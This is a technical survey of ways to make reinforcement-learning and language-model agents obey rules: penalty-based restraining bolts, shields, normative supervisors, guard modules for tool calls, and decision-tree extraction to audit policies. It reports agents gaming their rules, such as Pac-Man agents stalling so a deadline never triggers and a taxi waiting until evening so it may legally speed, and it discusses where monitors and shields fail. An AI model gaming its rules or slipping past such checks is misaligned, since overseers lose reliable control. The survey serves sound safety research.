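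Neufeld and colleagues prove that, with the computed weights, every optimal policy respects the ranking in this way. No ranking is necessary if the norms don't conflict, meaning that in every state at least one action is best for all norms at once. One policy can then minimise the discounted number of violations of each norm.

Because the theorem concerns discounted violations, a policy that satisfies it may break a norm twice later to avoid breaking it once now. With γ = 0.9, for example, two violations seven steps from now count as 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, which is less than one violation now. An auditor who counts violations without discounting them could prefer a different policy.

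### Results in the merchant game

In the first test of the ordered bolts, the merchant had to reach the market before sundown and stay out of dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked higher. Every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. With only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, although crossing the second would have led to more resources.

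The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The deadline norm is more important but has the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant already has a reason to go to the market, where it earns points. The merchant also has a reason to enter the second dangerous area, and only the penalty keeps it out. The size of a penalty therefore doesn't indicate how important the norm is.

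The program computed a penalty of 2.9 for the duty to avoid danger and 67.7 for the duty to unload after an attack. The team had previously used 5 and 120.

Because each norm has its own Q-function, people can switch a norm off by dropping its term from the sum and switch it back on later. They may have to repeat the linear program, but not the more demanding first step. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with the ban on taking wood and a permission that came into force after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the permission was in force, and then obeyed the ban again.

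The theorems don't cover what happens after such a switch. If the stored Q-values describe a policy that never takes wood, they may not show that a detour to a distant tree has become worthwhile. The merchant would then take wood only from trees it happened to pass.

The computation is also slow and memory-intensive. For the conflict between the deadline and the dangerous areas, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. Value iteration also requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes, which ordinary Q-learning does not need.

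### When training stops short of the optimum

The guarantee applies to optimal policies, but Q-learning is only certain to reach one in the limit. The smallest possible penalties are risky when a policy is only close to optimal. With a penalty of 103.2 on the small map, obeying is worth 75.37 points and taking the wood is worth 75.33, so an error of 0.04 in the agent's estimates could make it take the wood.

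A larger penalty leaves more room for error in training. Suppose that some policy breaks no norms and that the trained policy's combined value is within δ of the best possible. If G is the most the agent could gain in its main task by breaking a norm, and w is the penalty, the discounted number of violations is at most (G + δ) / w. On the small map, G is 67.7. With δ = 10, a penalty of 1,000 keeps this number below 0.08, while a penalty of 103.2 gives a limit of 0.75. Taking the wood counts as 0.656 discounted violations, so the smaller penalty doesn't rule it out. Nobody knows δ for a trained policy unless they know the best possible value.

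A trained policy can fall well short of compliance, as an earlier experiment shows. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) used a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects food in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a special pellet, the player can eat ghosts for extra points, but a norm in the experiment forbade this. Over 1,000 test games, an ordinary agent ate an average of 0.851 ghosts per game, and an agent trained with penalties still ate 0.142.

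Neufeld also trained an agent that always put avoiding violations first, so the size of the penalty didn't matter. It ate exactly as many ghosts, which suggests that a higher penalty would not have helped. When a separate module blocked forbidden moves, the number of ghosts eaten fell to 0.001, so the agents could have avoided nearly all of these violations. More likely, they had not finished learning after 9,000 games.

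### Scaling up to neural networks

The merchant game is small enough for a table of Q-values. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) applied normative restraining bolts to a larger Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. It used two standard neural-network learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts action probabilities directly. Both received the state of each norm's automaton as an additional input.

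The player gets 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each ghost and 500 for winning, and loses a point per step. The team combined four norms:

- Don't eat ghosts.
- As an exception, you may eat blue ghosts.
- Eat a ghost before your score reaches 100.
- After eating a ghost, pause for one turn.

Computing the penalties exactly was not feasible for a game of this size, so an optimisation program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points for each rulebook, training five policies per combination. The longest training runs took about five hours per policy on one processor core, so the search for one rulebook could require about 2,500 core-hours.

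Neufeld and colleagues also gave up the strict ranking. They point out that if avoiding collisions has absolute priority, a self-driving car should stay in the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They instead rated each policy in their search by adding its game score to its compliance with each norm, each scaled to a maximum of 1. They multiplied compliance by b for lower-ranked norms and by b² for higher-ranked ones. With b = 10, an improvement of one percentage point on a higher-ranked norm counts as much as ten points on a lower-ranked one.

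When the rulebook required an early meal but permitted eating only blue ghosts, a higher b led to slightly fewer missed meals but many more violations of the ban on eating orange ghosts. The team wanted to avoid this trade-off.

The following results are averages over 20 policies, each tested in 10,000 games. "Missed meals" are failures to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points.

| Rulebook | Method | Violations per game | Games won | Score |
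|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 ghosts eaten, 0.73 missed meals, for comparison | 85% | 1,498 |
| No ghosts | DQN | 0.009 ghosts eaten | 93% | 869 |
| No ghosts | PPO | 0.005 ghosts eaten | 89% | 839 |
| No ghosts except blue ones | DQN | 0.053 orange ghosts eaten | 90% | 1,214 |
| No ghosts except blue ones | PPO | 0.024 orange ghosts eaten | 88% | 963 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO | 0.056 missed meals | 83% | 1,441 |
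| No ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | PPO | 0.036 missed meals, 1.03 ghosts eaten | 82% | 909 |
| No ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | DQN | 0.41 missed meals, 0.09 ghosts eaten | 18% | 44 |
| The same, with a pause after eating | PPO | 0.033 missed meals, 1.10 ghosts eaten, 0.003 missed pauses | 90% | 1,030 |

The results for simple bans are good. Agents trained with PPO also handled the conflict between the two duties well. The player has to eat one ghost but should eat no more, so it would ideally eat exactly one per game.

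A low violation count can reflect excessive caution. When eating blue ghosts was allowed, the PPO agents broke the rule less often than the DQN agents, but they ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.90. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO had more trouble telling the two ghosts apart with the information it received.

The DQN agents failed badly on the conflict. They missed the meal in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in at least half of the games they neither missed the meal nor ate a ghost. This is possible only if their score never reached 100, either because a ghost caught them early or because they held back from collecting food. Holding back would avoid both penalties, since the deadline depends on a score that the agent controls, so a penalty can give an agent a reason to stall even though it removes the reward for stalling.

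*RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties that a program can check, recommends penalising agents only for what they do, never for what they fail to do. That recommendation can't be applied to deadlines, because missing one is a failure to act. The paper also advises against training on penalties alone, since agents without a reward for the outcome never completed their tasks.

### Learning from images

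In other experiments, Neufeld and colleagues gave the DQN agents images of the game instead of a list of features. These agents ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game when all ghosts were forbidden. When blue ghosts were allowed, the agents ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, about twice as many as the agents given features. The ghosts turn pale when the player can eat them, which makes their colours hard to distinguish.

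The agents violated the duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points an average of 0.14 times per game, and won 65% of games. Training did not produce good policies for any of the rulebooks with conflicting norms. The team attributes this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and being penalized for it, which makes the connection hard to learn when eating ghosts is also penalized.

The experiments assumed a correct labelling function, so the agents received correct automaton states even when the input was images. The results therefore don't measure the effect of grounding errors.

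Under the ban on all ghosts, the restraining bolts did clearly better than two methods that plan with answer set programming, which had previously reached 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. When the ban had an exception for blue ghosts, the results were mixed. The better of the two planning methods reached 0.03 violations per game and a score of 1,139. PPO had slightly fewer violations but a lower score, while DQN scored higher with more violations. The team took the other methods' figures from an earlier publication and trained its own agents on more games.

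### Violations worth their price

A general objection to penalties is that an agent can still gain by breaking a rule if the reward is large enough. Alcaraz notes that this may happen if rewards have no upper limit. Even a moderate change in rewards can make a violation worthwhile. On the small merchant map, a penalty of 120 points is enough to prevent the merchant from taking wood. If the market starts paying 200 points for wood instead of 100, the penalty has to exceed 156, and a merchant that retrains with the old penalty will learn to take the wood.

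One reply is that the penalty can be higher. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, a finite penalty for failure is enough to make the best policy safe, and a higher one doesn't make the policy any less optimal. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, but an engineer who can choose a high one doesn't need to know it. Neufeld cites a similar result for norms, that if a fully compliant policy exists, some weight makes every optimal policy compliant.

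This answers the objection for a fixed task with known rewards and an optimal policy. A high penalty is less reliable outside these conditions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) examines policies that keep some randomness in their choices. For these policies, a high enough penalty can make the risk as small as desired, but it is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

High penalties can also interfere with other goals. In the Pac-Man experiments, setting the penalty for eating ghosts too high led to more missed meals. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) found that simulated driving agents trained with weighted penalties either drove fast and broke many rules or drove slowly and broke few.

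Another approach is to avoid trading violations against reward. Alcaraz discusses a separate Q-function for violations, which allows an agent to put compliance first and consider its own task only when choosing between equally compliant actions. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) places obligations on an agent as constraints, using a logic designed for agents that act under uncertainty. No reward, however large, can then outweigh a violation. But strict priority brings back the problem of the car that avoids violations by never leaving the garage.

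People may sometimes want an agent to break a rule for a good enough reason. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) makes this case for emergencies, using a simulated car that plans its route under traffic rules. It assigns penalties to the rules so that the planner can distinguish between violations when full compliance is not the best option. To do the same for a learning agent, someone has to decide how much reward would justify each violation. If the penalty for running a red light equals the reward for arriving ten minutes earlier, the agent has a reason to run the light whenever doing so would save more than ten minutes, even without an emergency. To prevent this, whoever writes the rules has to make the exception depend on an atom for "emergency", and the labelling function has to recognise emergencies.

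## Blocking forbidden actions while the agent runs

A shield is a module that checks each step of the run and blocks any action that would break a rule or risk breaking it, whereas a penalty makes the action less attractive but leaves it available. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes pre-shields, which remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, from post-shields, which let the policy choose and then replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

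### Computing a shield

The computation needs a rule and a model of the environment that lists the possible outcomes of each action in each state. In the following grid, the rule is □¬forbidden, and the agent has to get from the top left corner to the goal.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | start | | ice | goal |
| Row 2 | | | ice | |
| Row 1 | | | forbidden | |

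The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. When it tries to leave an icy cell, it may slide one cell down instead.

The program starts with a list of the 11 cells that are not forbidden. It keeps a cell only if at least one move from there is certain to end in a cell still on the list. The icy cell (3,2) fails this test because every move from it may end in the forbidden cell below. Once (3,2) is off the list, (3,3) fails too, because every move from it may end in (3,2). The remaining nine cells all pass, so the program stops. From each of these cells, the agent can obey the rule forever.

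The shield then removes every move that could take the agent out of the nine cells, namely "right" in column 2 and "left" in column 4. A filter that checked only the next cell would let the agent step onto (3,3), which is not forbidden, but chance would then determine whether the agent entered a forbidden cell.

For a rule that depends on history, the program does the same calculation on pairs of a cell and an automaton state. The number of pairs can be very large, as it was in training.

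An exact shield of this kind guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, however bad the learned policy is. According to Tappler and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if the model is complete and faithful in everything that matters for safety. For example, it fails if the agent can also slip sideways out of (2,1) and the model leaves this out. The shield can also make the task impossible. In this grid, every route to the goal crosses the ice, so the shielded agent never gets there.

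### Allowing some risk

A probabilistic shield uses the probability of each outcome. Suppose the agent slides in 10% of its attempts to leave an icy cell. Stepping onto the ice from (2,2) then carries a 10% risk of ending in the forbidden cell, even if the agent leaves the ice as directly as it can. The risk from (2,3) is only 1%, because the agent would have to slide twice in a row.

The shield calculates these risks over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. With a horizon of two steps, it would calculate the risk of the move from (2,3) as zero, because the forbidden cell is three steps away.

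Tappler and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available. Let v(a) be the highest achievable probability of keeping the rule within the horizon after action a, and let v* be the highest such value among all actions in that state. The shield blocks a if

v(a) < λ · v*

where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For three actions with risks of 1%, 2% and 3%, v* is 99%, and the result depends on λ as follows:

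| Risk | v(a) | λ = 0.99 (limit 98.01%) | λ = 0.98 (limit 97.02%) | λ = 0.97 (limit 96.03%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 2% | 98% | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| 3% | 97% | blocked | blocked | allowed |

With λ = 0.98, the agent in the grid is allowed to cross the ice in the top row but not in the middle row, so it can now reach the goal.

Because the limit is relative, at least one action is always available, but λ doesn't cap the absolute risk. If the safest action has only a 60% chance of keeping the rule, a shield with λ = 0.98 also allows an action with a 41% risk of breaking it. Small risks also add up. An agent that crosses the top row 100 times has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

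The calculation also assumes that the agent will take the safest moves afterwards, which the shield doesn't enforce. Suppose the agent stands on the ice at (3,3) and keeps pressing "up" against the wall. With a long enough horizon, "up" has a 98.1% chance of keeping the rule there, above the limit of 97.02%. If the agent slides to (3,2), "up" has an 89.1% chance, above that cell's limit of 88.2%. The shield allows each of these moves, but an agent that keeps pressing "up" will eventually slide into the forbidden cell.

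Engineers often have no model to start from, so Tappler and colleagues learn one from the agent's runs. Their first shield allows every action. After a number of training runs, a program reduces the recorded states to the features that matter for safety, merges histories that lead to similar futures, and estimates how likely each outcome is. It computes a new shield from this model, and the cycle repeats. In slippery gridworlds, the later shields prevented many violations. Early violations still happen, because the program can't learn where the danger is without them.

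### A supervisor that reasons about norms

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a filter that applies norms written in defeasible deontic logic. It receives the current state and the possible actions, and passes on only the actions that comply with the norms. The trained policy then picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value. They tested the filter on Pac-Man with a ban on eating ghosts.

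The ban mentions eating, but Pac-Man's actions are north, south, east, west and stop. The supervisor therefore needs rules that carry the ban over to these actions. With simplified names, the rules for moving north are:

```
⇒O  ¬eat
ghost_scared, ghost_in_north_range, O(¬eat)  ⇒O  ¬north
```

At each step, a translator turns the game state into facts and works out which ghosts are in range. A ghost is in range of a move if it is at most one cell away from where the move leads, because its next move is unknown. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,4). The theorem prover SPINdle derives that going north is prohibited. Standing still is also prohibited, because the ghost is right next to Pac-Man. The other three directions are allowed unless a wall blocks them.

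Sometimes no action complies, for example when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then tests each action by adding an obligation to perform it, and scores the action by subtracting the number of norms defeated from the number that apply. An action that complies with two norms and violates one scores 1. The supervisor selects the action with the highest score and lets the policy break ties. All norms count equally, so one grave violation lowers the score less than two trivial ones. The supervisor also saves a report of each violation with the state of the game.

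The experiments used two policies, each playing 100 games per test. The "safe" policy had learned to avoid all ghosts, and the "hungry" one had learned to hunt scared ghosts for points.

| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No supervisor | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | No supervisor | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
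| Safe | Eat no ghosts | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry | The same, and avoid dangerous places | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The full ban lowered the hungry policy's score by 292 points. The ghosts it had eaten before the ban were worth 340 points per game, so losing those points is enough to explain the drop, and the filter doesn't seem to have made the policy play worse otherwise.

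The norm about dangerous places came from the violation reports, which pointed to four spots in the maze. At some, a ghost can corner Pac-Man, and at others, Pac-Man can eat a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost isn't scared until the pellet is gone, so the ban doesn't yet apply when the policy chooses the move. Neufeld and colleagues report that the new norm eliminated violations, but the difference is a single blue ghost eaten in 100 games. A hundred games without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3% of games.

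A shield computed from a model of the ghosts' movements could have found such places without waiting for violations. Alcaraz criticises the supervisor for looking only one move ahead, since an action that is legal now can lead to an unavoidable violation later. When every action is illegal, the policy is also a poor basis for choosing among them, because it learned to predict reward, not future violations.

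### Advisers that argue during training

Alcaraz therefore moved the reasoning about norms from run time to training. In his design, π-NoCCHIO, each stakeholder has an avatar, which is a set of arguments and attacks between them. After each training step, the avatars judge the state the agent has reached.

In his running example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. A norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar attacks the norm with the argument that the vehicle is a taxi. The avatar for law enforcement attacks this exception with the argument that there is a parking space nearby. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that these attack, and repeats this with the rest. Nothing attacks the argument about the parking space, so the program rejects the exception and the norm applies. The taxi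 receives a violation signal of −1, which trains the separate Q-function that lets it put compliance before reward.

An operator can remove the avatars after training, which keeps the stakeholders' arguments confidential, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. But without the avatars, nothing stops a policy that has learned badly from taking a forbidden action. Speed need not prevent an operator from keeping them, since computing the accepted arguments took an average of 6 milliseconds for a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks.

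Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid with two avatars and three norms, which concerned driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points and broke no norms. In a variant with less time pressure, it waited until evening to pick up its passenger, because a taxi running late with a passenger is allowed to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. He assessed the trained behaviour by watching a separate run, so the tests don't provide a violation rate over many runs.

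### Separating moral reasons from the choice of action

GRACE, a design by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, keeps the reasoning in the running system. It has three modules:

- The Moral Module derives which types of action are permissible, such as "report a risk of harm", from explicit reasons and priorities between them.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which can be of almost any design, and proposes a concrete action.
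- The Guard checks whether the proposal belongs to a permissible type, and rejects it if it doesn't.

A Moral Advisor, which can be a person or a committee, corrects the reasons when the system behaves wrongly. The design builds partly on *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), which added an ethics module to a reinforcement learning agent.

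Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private data and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the Moral Module permits only actions that protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger. The module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the rule to protect private data.

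The next message is the same, except that the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule about wishes, and no priority settles the conflict. The Moral Module therefore permits both reporting the danger and respecting the wish, and the Decision-Making Module chooses between them. If it chooses to call for help, the Guard can reject the call because the number isn't an emergency number. But the Guard has no basis for blocking a decision to respect the wish, so it can't make up for the priority missing from the reasons.

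The example shows how the modules would work together. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but leave the evaluation to future work.

### Rules for language-model agents

Agents based on large language models act by calling tools, for example to run code or transfer money. A program can intercept such a call and check it before it takes effect. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for this purpose. The following rule makes the agent ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family:

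```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A rule's trigger can be an action, a change of state or the end of the task. The rule takes effect if all its checks are true. It can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prepared action or have the language model reconsider. The language has no priorities between rules, so a rule's author has to write an exception as a further check. It also has no temporal operators, so the author has to put anything that depends on history into the code that implements a check.

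*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) supports more expressive rules. A language model extracts rules in linear temporal logic from policy documents and groups them by the actions they concern. Before an action, the system uses the history of the run and external tools to decide which atoms are true, and checks the relevant rules. Each rule has a learned weight. The system compares the probabilities its model assigns to the situation with and without the action, and blocks the action if the difference is below a threshold. An action that breaks a rule with a low weight can therefore pass if omitting the action would break a rule with a higher weight.

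| System and test | Compliance | False blocks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, risky code | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | 58 of the 333 were harmless | 2.8 ms per check |
| AgentSpec, simulated household robot | No hazardous task completed | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1.1 ms per check |
| AgentSpec, simulated driving | Complied in all 8 scenarios | Not measured | Not measured |
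| ShieldAgent, recorded web tasks | Judged 90–92% of runs correctly | 4.0–5.6% of safe runs | 31–34 s per run |

The figures for code are totals over 25 categories of risk. Of the 89 programs that AgentSpec did not flag, 58 did not contain the flaw that the agent had been told to write. Excluding those 58, AgentSpec flagged 91% of the programs. The delays exclude the time a user needs to answer.

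Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, so the results give little evidence about dangers that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule banned all pouring, even water onto a houseplant. Another enforced the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. For the household robot, the paper gives 95.56% as both the precision and the share of risky cases caught. That share is the recall, which the paper also gives as 70.96%, so at least one of these recall figures must be wrong.

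Chen and colleagues also let ShieldAgent advise a web agent while it worked. Among completed tasks, the share that complied with all policies rose from 23% to 51% on the software platform GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a map service. Because these figures exclude failed tasks, they don't show whether the advice made the agent fail more often. ShieldAgent relied largely on GPT-4o, and a newer model might judge more accurately.

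### Blocking compared with training

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in training | Few or no violations if the policy is optimal | Correct atoms in training, suitable penalties | The agent can learn a compliant route, but may stall |
| Exact shield | No violations, whatever the policy | All possible outcomes, correct atoms during the run | The goal may become unreachable |
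| Probabilistic shield | A limit on the extra risk of each step | The probabilities of all outcomes as well | More routes stay open |
| Normative supervisor | No action that the norms prohibit at that moment, if another is available | Rules for the immediate effects of each action | Little loss in Pac-Man beyond the forbidden points |
| Rule languages for tool calls | Only that the checks run | Code or a model that evaluates each check | Some safe tasks fail |

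Blocking has worked better than penalties in direct comparisons. In Neufeld's later Pac-Man experiment, a filter prevented nearly all the violations that agents trained with penalties still committed. But a filter can fail when its atoms or predictions are inaccurate, as the robot arm's violations showed.

A policy trained without a shield may also perform badly with one. In the grid, such a policy would rank "right" highest in both (2,3) and (2,2). If an exact shield blocks both moves and the next best choices are "down" and "up", the agent will go back and forth between the two cells forever. Training with the shield in place lets the policy learn to work around it. But the policy then gets no experience of the blocked actions and may choose them if someone later removes the shield.

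### Whose reason a blocked action shows

Suppose the agent at (2,2) tries to go right, a probabilistic post-shield with λ = 0.98 blocks the move, and the agent goes up instead. The shield's log can record the rule, the 10% risk and the limit that the move exceeded. This record fully explains why the agent did not go right, but it doesn't explain why the policy preferred to go right or show whether the policy has learned anything about the ice.

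A different policy might have learned to avoid the ice and gone up by itself. The two agents would take the same path, and an engineer could distinguish them only by the record of the block. A pre-shield eliminates this difference too, because it removes "right" before either policy chooses. The log then shows that the move was unavailable, but not whether the policy would have made it. An engineer can also record the Q-values of the removed actions, which show how the policy ranks the moves but not which features of the situation led to this ranking.

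GRACE has the same limit. The Moral Module can justify permitting the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the patient's wish, but the Decision-Making Module, which may be a neural network, chooses between them. To find out what a policy has learned about a rule, people have to examine its choices with the shield switched off, preferably in a simulator.

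## Extracting readable rules from a trained policy

With the shield switched off, an engineer can record what a policy does in thousands of situations, but the record is only a long list of states and actions. Extraction condenses it into a readable form such as a decision tree, a short program or a set of logic rules. Some engineers then replace the network with the extracted rules, in which case only the rules' behaviour matters. Others keep the network running and use the rules to describe it, which works only if the rules and the network choose the same actions.

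### Fitting a decision tree to a network

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the ball above the paddle?", in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. One way to extract a tree from a trained network is to record the network's choices and fit a tree to them. However, the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to states that the network never visited, for which the tree has no examples. An older imitation method called DAgger solves this by letting the tree act and recording what the network would have done in the same states.

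Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAgger by taking into account how much a wrong action would cost. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the network act for some runs, and record each state and the network's action.
2. Give each state a weight, which is the Q-value of the network's action minus the Q-value of the worst action.
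3. Draw a new training set in which states with a high weight appear more often, and fit a tree to it.
4. Let this tree act, record what the network would have done in each state the tree visits, and add these examples to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best in validation.

In the office world, suppose the agent has its coffee and is four moves from the office, with a discount factor of 0.9. The best move is worth 0.9³, or 0.73. In an open corridor, the worst move is a step backwards, which adds two moves and is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the weight is 0.14. Next to a decoration, the worst move ends the run and is worth nothing, so the weight is 0.73. The training set therefore contains the state next to the decoration about five times as often as the one in the corridor, and the tree has to choose the right move there even if this leads to more detours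 elsewhere.

The weights make the trees much smaller. In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions together) that won every point, as the original network did. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart. The tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and still scored 4% lower than the network.

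Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a program can verify them, but a tree that a program can verify may still be hard for a person to understand. The VIPER tree for Pong, for example, has 384 questions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that although people can trace which conditions led a VIPER tree to an action in a given state, they can't work through a deep tree in their heads.

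### Policies written as programs

A program can be shorter than a decision tree because it can calculate. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) had an engineer write a sketch, a grammar for the programs the search may consider. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed "if … then … else" and a standard type of controller that steers a sensor reading towards a target. The search had to find the controllers' numerical parameters and the conditions for switching between controllers.

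The search starts from a trained network. It tries programs similar to the current one, tunes their parameters, and keeps the program whose outputs are closest to the network's on a set of recorded situations. It then runs this program, adds the new situations to the set, and repeats until the reward stops improving. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes this as imitation through DAgger, which is also the basis of VIPER.

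One of the resulting programs controls the car's acceleration. In simplified form, it is:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line
then adjust acceleration to bring engine speed to 0.44
else adjust acceleration to bring engine speed to 0.40
```

One program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. The programs completed laps but performed worse than the networks they imitated. They did drive more smoothly, tolerate more sensor noise and transfer better to unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues attribute the smoother driving to the constraints in the sketch. Because the engineer writes the sketch before the search begins, much of what makes the programs readable comes from the engineer.

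### What later work achieved

Both methods date from 2018, and researchers have since improved on them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a successor to VIPER that earns higher reward and matches the network more closely, as well as a version for several agents acting together. But trees still lose performance on harder tasks. *DiPRL* (2026) compared VIPER trees with the PPO networks they came from. The trees did equally well at balancing a pole. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, the trees scored 0.55 and the networks 0.97. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the trees scored 164 and the networks 283.

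*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited trees to 1,024 leaves, the end points that specify actions. These trees performed about as well as their networks on most tasks but far worse on HalfCheetah and a simulated walking robot. The limit on leaves is a plausible reason, since VIPER's tree for HalfCheetah had almost 4,900. Another possible reason is that the forces used to control robots vary continuously, while a simple leaf holds a single fixed value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the difference between the network's output and the leaf's value a quantisation error.

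In the pruning experiments on LunarLander, the tree did much better than its network, possibly because the network had overfitted. To do better, the tree must have acted differently from the network, so such a tree is a good replacement for the network but a poor description of it.

### Fidelity and its limits

Fidelity is how often an extracted set of rules chooses the same action as the policy it describes:

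fidelity = test states in which both choose the same action / all test states

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) measures fidelity on 20,000 examples held back from training. If errors are independent, a tree with 98% fidelity has only a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of reproducing a whole run of 100 steps. To reproduce 95% of such runs, it would need 99.95% fidelity.

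Published trees can be well below this level. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) reduced a PPO policy for switching connections in a power grid to a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the policy's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. If decisions were independent, it would match ten in a row only 9% of the time. Agreement rose to 99.9% when they counted the top three actions. This may be good enough for an operator who wants suggestions, but an investigator asking why the policy opened a particular switch needs a tree that matches the policy's exact action.

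Errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few unusual situations, more runs will match from start to finish than calculated. But a single different action can lead to states where the tree and the policy disagree more often. An auditor can measure the match rate directly by starting both from the same states and counting how many whole runs match.

Fidelity also weights all mistakes equally. Bastani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor, and this is one version of their example. The agent starts in the middle, 100 moves from either exit. The network moves it left 98 times and then through a side door to a reward of 300. The left exit gives no reward, and the right exit gives 299.5.

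| Extracted rule | Same action as the network | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 99 of 100 steps | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 100 steps | 299.5 |

The first rule has higher fidelity but misses the only decision that matters. VIPER's weights are meant to prevent this, but they depend on the agent's Q-values. For a rulebook, the states that matter are those where a rule applies, and the Q-values may not reflect this. If a car is at a red light in 2% of its steps, a tree with 98% fidelity could be wrong at every red light. Fidelity is therefore worth reporting separately for the states where each rule applies.

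### The agent that watched the wrong paddle

Some researchers build the policy from readable parts to begin with. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced agents called SCoBots, which make every decision in stages:

1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size.
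2. Fixed functions calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed.
3. A small network chooses an action from these named values alone.
4. After training, VIPER turns the small network into a tree.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A decision tree for the game showed a problem nobody had noticed, which was that the agent largely ignored the ball and based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's. This worked because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%.

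To confirm the finding, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary networks trained on images fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed this dependence on seeing the opponent, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

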